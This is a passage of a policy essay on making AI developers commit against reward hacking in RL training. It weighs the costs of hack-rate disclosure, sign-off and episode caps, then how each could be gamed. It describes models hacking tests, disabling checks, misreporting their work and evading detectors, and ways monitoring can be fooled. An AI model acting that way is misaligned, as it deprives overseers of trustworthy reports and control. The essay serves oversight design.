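The sample would be much less informative about single environments and rare events. It would contain about 40 episodes from each of the 500 environments, which is enough to identify the 15 where the detector flags everything, but too few to show that one environment's rate had risen from 1% to 4%. In the earlier example, where serious cases of unauthorised communication rose from 10 in the first stage to 200 in the last, a 2% sample would contain, on average, 0.2 of the early cases and 4 of the late ones. A developer that promised to count severe episodes would therefore have to monitor every episode. OpenAI already does this for RL with tools on its most capable models, so publishing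 the count would add little to its costs.

Sign-off needs very little computing power, since engineers can rescore a stored sample of past attempts without running the model again. Staff time could be harder to find. In the invented run, about 1.4% of the episodes that the detector passes are hacks, so reviewers would have to read about 7,100 transcripts to collect 100 of these misses for study. At five minutes each, that would take nearly 600 hours.

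### Delay

OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 suggest an upper bound on how long a safety review might delay training. In August, the company announced that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its research environments and expanded its monitoring. OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research. It later explained that the pause did not stop everything, because some work resumed under stronger controls.

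The other pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a flaw in how its environment looked up internet addresses and gained limited internet access. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

Routine sign-off should take far less time than either pause. During the pauses, OpenAI was dealing with security failures and, in August, also with evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, although the company said its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its engineers had to rebuild the systems that contain its models, which isn't necessary for reviewing a new grader.

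Sign-off could still become slow if a developer organised it badly. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 monthly changes in the earlier example need senior approval, and each review takes two days. If the run stopped for every review and reviewers took them one at a time, a month's changes would delay it by 40 days. If training continued on the last approved reward during reviews, only the changes would be late. But when engineers already know that reward is faulty, stopping the run is worth the delay, because continuing would reinforce the hack.

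Pauses also forgo more progress as development speeds up. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that pace, a two-week pause forgoes about as much progress as a four-week pause would have a year before.

### Skills that need long episodes

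A cap on episode length could reduce capability much more, because the model learns nothing from a task when every attempt scores zero. Suppose a task takes 300 to 600 tool calls and the developer caps episodes at 200. All eight attempts would end unfinished and score zero, and spending more computing power on the task would not change that.

The developer could split the task into parts and test each one. This works well when engineers can test a half-finished product, such as one module of a program, but badly when an early decision looks fine for hundreds of steps and then turns out to be wrong, such as choosing a file format that can't hold a later stage's output.

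Small errors also accumulate over a long task. If a model gets each step right 99.5% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it will finish a 200-step task about 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task less than 1% of the time. To finish the longer task 37% of the time, it would have to make a fifth as many errors or learn to repair them. Training on short episodes can make each step more reliable, but it gives a model no practice in noticing a mistake it made 600 steps earlier.

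However, short episodes yield more scores for the same amount of work. In the earlier comparison of two ten-billion-token runs, short episodes produce a million scores and long episodes only 10,000. A cap might even make training more efficient for skills that short tasks can teach. The capability lost to a cap therefore depends on how much of a model's ability on long tasks carries over from short ones.

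There is little evidence on how much capability a model would lose by being trained on short episodes. OpenAI's long-running model can't be used to measure the loss without a comparison model trained on short episodes, and outsiders have no public curve from which to estimate it. Well-known trends relate computing power to performance in pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, but Dwarkesh Patel told Amodei in the interview *We are near the end of the exponential* that RL has "no publicly known scaling law".

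METR's time horizons, which measure the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person, can't supply the missing evidence. A model's horizon depends on its pretraining, all its RL and the tools it has, so we can't tell from a long horizon whether long episodes produced it. A horizon also can't be converted into a cap, because a task that takes a person a day might take a model 50 tool calls or 5,000.

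A version of the three-copy experiment described earlier could measure the loss in capability directly. The developer would train each copy with the same computing power, rather than until all three were equally capable, and compare their results on long tasks. If the copy trained on short episodes did nearly as well as the others, a cap on episode length would reduce capability only slightly.

Restricting outcome-based reward to mathematics and code with hidden tests would exclude much of the office work that Epoch AI describes as a growing area of training. Cutting off credit after one step, as MONA does, keeps the long episodes but requires an overseer to judge every step. An episode of 1,000 steps would need 1,000 approvals instead of one final score, and the model could learn no more about long-term planning than the overseer already knew.

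### When removing a reward improves the model

A commitment can appear to reduce capability more than it does. A model that can no longer hack its tests will earn less reward, but it may do the intended task better, as happened in the MONA coding experiment.

The GRPO formula shows one way this can happen. Suppose two of eight attempts solve a task honestly, two hack the tests and four fail. The grader counts four successes, and each gets an advantage of +1. If the developer closes the loophole, the hacks fail too, and each honest solution gets about +1.73. With the loophole open, the hacks therefore reduce the advantage of each honest solution by about 42%, and are reinforced as strongly as the honest solutions.

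If every attempt in the 15 broken environments is a successful hack, the model learns nothing useful from 3% of the run's episodes. Repairing those environments would make that computing power useful for training, and publishing the rate would give the developer another reason to repair them.

Bad behaviour can also make a developer lose an entire release. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. It was also less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by Zvi. OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through more RL. Published accounts don't link these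 faults to particular rewards, so sign-off might not have prevented them. But a few days of review would be worthwhile if it occasionally saved a company from repeating months of training.

### Information for rivals

A single percentage would reveal little about a company's methods, but the more useful disclosure, which gives rates for each type of environment and each stage of training, would reveal more. For example, if spreadsheet tasks appeared in the figures for the first time, competitors would learn that the company had begun to train on them. They could also get a rough idea of the scale of its RL from episode counts.

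thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that companies are giving embedded evaluators less than full employee-like access partly to protect their intellectual property. OpenAI, however, has published its models' progress on a measure of text prediction even though it considers the figures competitively sensitive.

A developer could limit the loss by publishing the overall rate and the counts of severe episodes, and showing the rest only to its evaluators. Approval logs could also stay inside the company. A public cap on episode length would reveal roughly how long the company's longest training episodes are, but rivals probably couldn't do much with that.

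### The disadvantage of holding back alone

These capability losses all matter more if competitors don't bear them too. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made this argument in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), writing that OpenAI increasingly makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. They said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic had made a similar argument when it dropped its pause pledge.

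Altman had sounded less worried in September. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports that he accepted the burden of safety cases and monitoring, and said companies should begin without waiting for legislation. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," he wrote. The two positions are compatible if a company acts alone on measures that burden it little and seeks agreement on the rest.

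Anthropic's own delay gives some idea of what a company will do alone. On the same day in November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next frontier model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security and related work, with more than 100 to follow. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and Amodei called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

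Outsiders cannot independently confirm this cost. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the TechTrenches blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. It also quotes a warning in Anthropic's stock-market filing that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The shares closed almost 16% higher on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors valued the delay.

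Amodei (2026) also thinks competition can reward caution. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became more interested in the practice once candidates told them so. If he is right, a developer that published its reward-hacking rate might make up for some of the lost capability through hiring. This is testimony from the head of a company that benefits from his account, but the mechanism is plausible, especially for a practice that sacrifices little capability and that rivals can copy.

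### Shared standards

Altman and Brockman propose that developers agree on capability thresholds and demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. For the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it can monitor its model reliably. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published eight days earlier.

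They would measure capability mainly by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right),$$

where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gave to each token after seeing the ones before it. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Better predictions lower the number.

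According to InfoCom's summary of TechCrunch's reporting, Pachocki accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies. One likely reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. If one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, its perplexity on that word is 4. If another splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2, although both models gave the whole word the same probability.

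Pachocki also concedes that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. This is a serious gap for training-process commitments, because RL can make a model much better at reasoning, or much more inclined to hack, without improving its predictions of ordinary text. The other evaluations would have to detect such changes. Altman and Brockman leave open how anyone would enforce the limits.

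Amodei wants legislation that provides for embedded evaluators, tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, and mandatory risk assessments that cover internal training. The law could also block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one, a delay he compares to a reactor's control rod, as Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*.

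Anthropic plans to try a 14-day waiting period. Amodei wants a period four to six times as long for everyone. Anthropic calls its version an experiment and may extend it, but the difference roughly indicates how much longer a company is willing to wait when its rivals have to wait too.

### What one developer could afford

By this standard, a developer could publish its reward-hacking rate even if no competitor did. Doing so takes little compute, and the developer can keep the most revealing details private. The main risk is reputational, because the only company to publish a rate will look worse than competitors that publish nothing. A common definition of the rate would reduce this problem. It could come from the safety standards body that, according to Zvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up by early 2027.

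Developers could also adopt sign-off on its own without losing much capability, provided that training continues during most reviews. OpenAI has already accepted a more demanding requirement for whole runs, and it acknowledges that its safety cases and evidence requirements slow its releases.

Unlike a one-off delay, a general cap on episode length could put a developer further behind the longer it lasted. If the cap made the developer's progress 10% slower than its rivals', the developer would be six weeks behind after about 14 months, which would match Anthropic's one-off delay, and the gap would keep growing. Few companies would keep such a promise alone, and one that did might soon fall behind the frontier, where the promise matters most. A narrower limit, such as cutting off credit for later results only where a monitor's judgement is part of the reward, would affect much less training,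 and a single developer could try it.

Joint adoption would remove most of the disadvantage among the companies that joined, but not their disadvantage against those that stayed out. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months, and he wants tighter export controls partly so that American companies have time to be careful. A shared cap that slowed progress by 10% would use up a six-month lead in five years, and one that halved the rate of progress would use it up in one year.

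## How each commitment could be gamed

A company that keeps a burdensome commitment while its rivals catch up has a reason to look for loopholes in the wording. Its staff can weaken the commitment without intending to deceive anyone. An engineer might leave a faulty environment out of the statistics, or a manager might ask whether a small edit needs a review, and each decision can look reasonable by itself. Countermeasures therefore have to work against ordinary pressure as well as deliberate evasion.

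### Lowering a published rate

The easiest way to lower a reward-hacking rate is to narrow the definition of reward hacking. In one of Gui's 20 coding tasks, which asked for a fix to a build failure, every model searched the installed packages. Gui's tables list such searches among the critical patterns, but Gui then argues that they were ordinary engineering for this task. This was the only pattern recorded for Claude Opus 4.8, so excluding it reduces the model's flagged tasks from one to none. Gui's argument is sensible, but a developer that has to publish its rate could find many similar reasons to exclude cases.

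The best countermeasure is for the developer to publish its definition of a hack before the run, with examples of borderline cases, and let outsiders rule on new cases without knowing how their rulings affect the total. This works for familiar hacks, but the developer can't define in advance a hack that no one has imagined.

A developer could also choose a weaker detector. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as detectors on public examples of reward hacking. Each detector's result was the probability that it would give a random hack a higher score than a random honest response, so guessing would get 0.5. On the same 5,021 examples, the best detector got 0.962 and the worst 0.817. For the four strongest detectors with full results, the share of hacks caught was 25 to 28 percentage points lower in the two datasets of long tool-use records than in the others.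 Those two datasets differ in other ways too, but they look more like frontier training episodes than the short examples do.

Changing what a detector reads can weaken it as much as replacing it. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) had GPT-5.4 judge the same hacks with and without the agent's commentary. At a 5% false-positive rate, GPT-5.4 caught 82% of hacks from the full record but only 44% from the tool calls and their results. If a developer with a true hack rate of 3.4% removed the commentary but kept correcting for detector error with the old recall of 82%, it would publish a rate of about 1.7%.

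The developer might even have a good excuse for removing the reasoning from the detector's input. When Quan and colleagues removed it from their examples, one small detector improved from 0.779 to 0.849, while a stronger one fell from 0.977 to 0.950. The remedy is to remeasure recall whenever the detector or its input changes, preferably with hacks the developer did not choose.

Leaving out environments would also work well, because hacking is more common in some environments than others. Gui's models made most of their hacking attempts on the hardest tasks, which a developer could exclude by calling them experimental. The developer could also dilute the rate by adding easy tasks. In the hypothetical run, adding 500,000 easy maths episodes with no flags would lower the flagged rate from 3% to 2%, while the number of flags stayed at 30,000. Publishing a rate for each type of environment and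 having auditors check the episode counts against the training logs would expose both tactics. But the developer could still move the difficult tasks to a separate run that the promise doesn't cover.

The most dangerous route is to train against the detector until the measured hacking rate falls, which can happen because the model stops hacking or because it switches to hacks that the detector misses. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), AI agents with permission to hack produced 505 confirmed hacks, and a review of their transcripts missed 33 of them (6.5%). Those 33 tended to resemble ordinary work. If training eliminated only the 472 hacks that the review caught, the measured rate would be zero, but the other 33 would remain. The rule against grading the chain of thought exists for a similar reason.

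A developer can still penalise hacks that one detector finds during training if it measures the published hack rate with a second detector that never affects training. That separation is hard to maintain. If managers train five versions of a model and keep the one with the lowest rate on the second detector, they are selecting for hacks that it also misses. Outside evaluators could hold the second detector and report its result only after the developer has chosen a version.

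### Seeded audits

A developer's training records alone can't show how many hacks its grader accepted. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves a version of this by comparing a case in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some are hacks. The grader gives the same feedback in both, so a monitor that sees only the training record can't tell them apart. Real detectors do better because they use outside knowledge of what a proper solution looks like, but someone has to test how good that knowledge is.

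In a seeded audit, outsiders plant known hacks and count how many the detector finds. They might write 200 hacked episodes in the developer's own environments and mix them into the stored episodes sent to the detector. The staff running the detector would not know which episodes were planted. The planted episodes must never be used in a training update, which would reinforce the hacks. The outsiders could also measure the false-positive rate by planting honest episodes that look suspicious.

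If the detector catches 120 of the 200 hacks, its estimated recall is 60%. The 95% interval is roughly

$$0.60 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{200}} \approx 0.60 \pm 0.07,$$

or about 53% to 67%. In the hypothetical run, with 3% of episodes flagged and a false-positive rate of 1%, that range of recall implies a true rate between about 3.0% and 3.8%. Halving the width of the interval for recall would take four times as many planted hacks.

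The interval accounts only for sampling error, and planted hacks may be easier to find than the run's own hacks. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) presents a method for generating synthetic hacks and a dataset covering 54 subcategories. Leading models had much more trouble detecting hacks that depend on the meaning of the task than hacks visible in the form of the code. Evaluators will probably plant too many of the visible kind, because they must be sure that each one is a hack. If recall on the run's own hacks were 30% instead of 60%, the true rate would be 6.9%, not 3.4%.

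The agents in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* mostly used known methods, such as reading the evaluation labels, and invented new exploits much less often. Planting variants of past hacks should therefore cover much of the hacking that models do, though recall on the planted hacks is best treated as an upper limit.

A developer could prepare for the audit by training its detector on hacks from earlier rounds. When Quan and colleagues trained a small detector on examples from all their sources, its score on new examples from those sources rose from 0.783 to 0.997. When they left one source out of training and tested on it, the average gain was only 0.036, and on one source the score fell from 0.869 to 0.729. A detector could therefore get a nearly perfect audit result even though it had become worse at spotting unfamiliar hacks. Evaluators would need new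 hacks from different authors each time, which would make repeated audits expensive.

### An analogy: published surgical death rates

Surgeons have faced a similar temptation to choose what goes into their statistics. In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both kinds of rate in November 1992. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in these two states with those elsewhere between 1987 and 1994.

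Illness among bypass patients before surgery, measured by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year, fell by 3.7% to 5.3% in the two states relative to other states. There was no such fall among heart-attack patients, whom hospitals can't easily select because they arrive as emergencies. Among heart-attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from a base of 9.4%, but the evidence on deaths was mixed.

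Publication also had a benefit, since more of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals. Dranove and colleagues still conclude that it did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Earlier studies found dramatic improvements in New York, but they followed only patients who had surgery, so turning away the sickest patients could make care look better.

Adjusting for illness did not solve the problem, because a surgeon who examines a patient learns things the database doesn't record. Engineers likewise know more about which environments invite hacking than any public category can express. The study's use of heart-attack patients suggests countering this by measuring something the company can't select. Evaluators could choose a fixed set of tasks and give them to every checkpoint. The results would show whether the model was becoming more inclined to hack, but not what training had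 rewarded.

The analogy is imperfect because a patient whom a surgeon turns away still needs treatment, while removing an exploitable environment from training harms nobody. Omitting the environment from the reported rate is a problem only if the developer still trains on it. Reward hacking is also much easier to redefine than death, so a published hacking rate is probably easier to manipulate than a mortality rate.

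A developer that reported its rate only to evaluators might feel less pressure both to manipulate it and to fix its environments. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) points to research in which both patient selection and quality improvements appeared when the results were public.

### Getting a change past sign-off

An engineer who wants to avoid a review could split a change into smaller ones. If a materiality threshold of 2% applied to each edit separately, three edits that each made training reinforce a different 1.5% of attempts would all escape review, although together they affected 4.5%. The three-tier rule described earlier prevents this within a run, because it measures every edit against the last fully approved reward. Between runs, reviewers may look only at what has changed since the previous run, so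 a developer should also compare the current reward with one from a year earlier.

A simpler way to avoid sign-off is to call a reward change a bug fix, and the engineer may sincerely believe it is one. Software can sort edits by the files they touch and their effect on scores, whatever their label. Evaluators can also reread a random sample of the edits that skipped sign-off. If 10 of 1,000 such edits each month were mislabelled, a sample of 50 would have about a 40% chance of including at least one, and over twelve monthly samples the chance would exceed 99%. But the model may have trained on the new reward for months before a mislabelled edit is sampled, and the evaluator still has to recognise the problem.

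Managers could also choose reviewers who rarely object. Drawing reviewers at random from a pool outside the training team would make this harder, but everyone in the pool would still work for the company. Counting objections doesn't identify weak reviewers, because a careful reviewer of good work will also rarely object.

Seeded audits could help here too. Evaluators could submit reward changes with known faults, and the training software would block those changes even if reviewers approved them. Senior reviewers could handle only a few of these tests, so their catch rate would be hard to estimate precisely. If they caught seven of ten in a year, the 95% interval for that rate would be about 40% to 89%.

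### An analogy: certifying the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a documented case of a misleading label and reviewers under pressure. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated some of the certification work to Boeing employees. The fullest account of the certification process is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff.

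In June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as "an addition to" an existing system called Speed Trim. They worried that calling it a new function would increase the certification work and pilot training required. A Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed to the plan. Boeing had a strong financial motive to avoid simulator training, which CBS News reports could have cost it up to $400 million on its contract with Southwest Airlines alone.

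In March 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more control over the aircraft at low speeds but did not re-evaluate the system. Hours after approving the redesign, it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. Boeing's chief project engineer, who had approved it, did not know that MCAS relied on a single sensor.

Similarly, a developer could describe a new reward as a repair to an old one, or enlarge an approved reward without repeating the original analysis. It could also hide the change in a large volume of documents. The committee's chair told reporters that Boeing gave the FAA "a massive amount of data" but never highlighted MCAS as new. Requiring every safety case to begin with a list of what is new would help if reviewers checked the list against the code.

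The pressure on reviewers would probably carry over as well. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. That year, one of these employees raised concerns about faulty sensor readings, but colleagues discounted the concerns and the FAA never heard about them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure notes that some failures to tell the FAA something important did not break the agency's rules. Letting reviewers contact outside evaluators directly might help, but only if they can do so without risking their jobs.

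Sign-off would be weaker than the aviation system in one way, because Boeing's reviewers acted for a regulator that could refuse certification, while a developer's internal reviewers need not answer to anyone outside the company. But a developer can rescore stored attempts after every edit and return to an earlier checkpoint, which is much easier than correcting aircraft already in service. The committee investigated a disaster, so its findings do not show how often delegated certification fails.

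### Getting around a limit on training

A developer could evade a cap on episode length by linking short episodes with saved notes. The model would write notes at the end of one episode and read them at the start of the next. With a cap of 200 tool calls, ten episodes could make up a 2,000-call task. If the developer scored all ten episodes on the final product, training would reward the model's earliest actions for results nearly 2,000 calls later.

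To prevent this, the commitment could count episodes as one if any saved material passes between them, and auditors could check that each episode starts from a clean copy of the environment. But a comment in a half-finished program can serve as a note, so a strict rule would stop the developer from training a model to continue its own earlier work, which customers want.

Learned estimates of later reward can undermine a cap on episode length, even without saved notes. Suppose a task takes 300 steps and pays a reward of 1 at the end if it succeeds, but the developer caps episodes at 100 steps. At step 40, the model can disable a check, which raises its chance of the final reward from 20% to 70%. Without such an estimate, the capped episode ends with no reward whether or not the model disables the check, so training does not favour disabling it.

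Now suppose the developer trains another model to estimate the reward still to come and adds this estimate to the score at the cap:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=1}^{100} r_t + V(s_{100}).$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $s_{100}$ is the situation at step 100, and $V$ is the estimate. The developer starts some episodes from saved situations at step 200 and runs them to the real reward at step 300, which trains the estimator to predict the value of each situation at step 200. Episodes from step 100 to step 200 then end with that estimate, which trains the estimator to do the same for situations at step 100.

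After enough training, $V(s_{100})$ is about 0.7 if the model disabled the check and 0.2 if it didn't. Disabling the check at step 40 therefore earns 0.5 more because of a reward 260 steps later, even though no episode exceeded 100 steps. This technique, called bootstrapping, is routine in RL, so a developer could defeat its own cap without meaning to.

The best countermeasure is to apply the cap to everything that contributes to a score, including the data used to train graders and estimators. This is hard because any good judge of an unfinished task uses some knowledge of how such tasks turn out. MONA relies on an overseer's predictions, and its protection failed when approval was based on the result of a later decision. A workable rule might allow predictions that overseers make without seeing the model's results and forbid estimates trained on those results. A grader trained on both kinds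 of data would still be hard to classify.

A developer could also train one model without the limit on episode length, then train a second model on transcripts of its successful long episodes. The second model would learn the first model's behaviour, perhaps including its hacks, without going through a long RL episode itself. To prevent this, the commitment would have to cover every model whose output enters the training data, and the developer would have to keep records that let auditors trace each transcript to its source.

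Such a rule would be hard to apply to models like Claude Mythos Preview, which learned partly from earlier models' transcripts. A developer that adopted a limit today might have to discard years of useful transcripts or exempt them, and any exemption would let new models learn the old habits. Public web text also includes output from other companies' models, and the developer cannot find out how those companies trained them.
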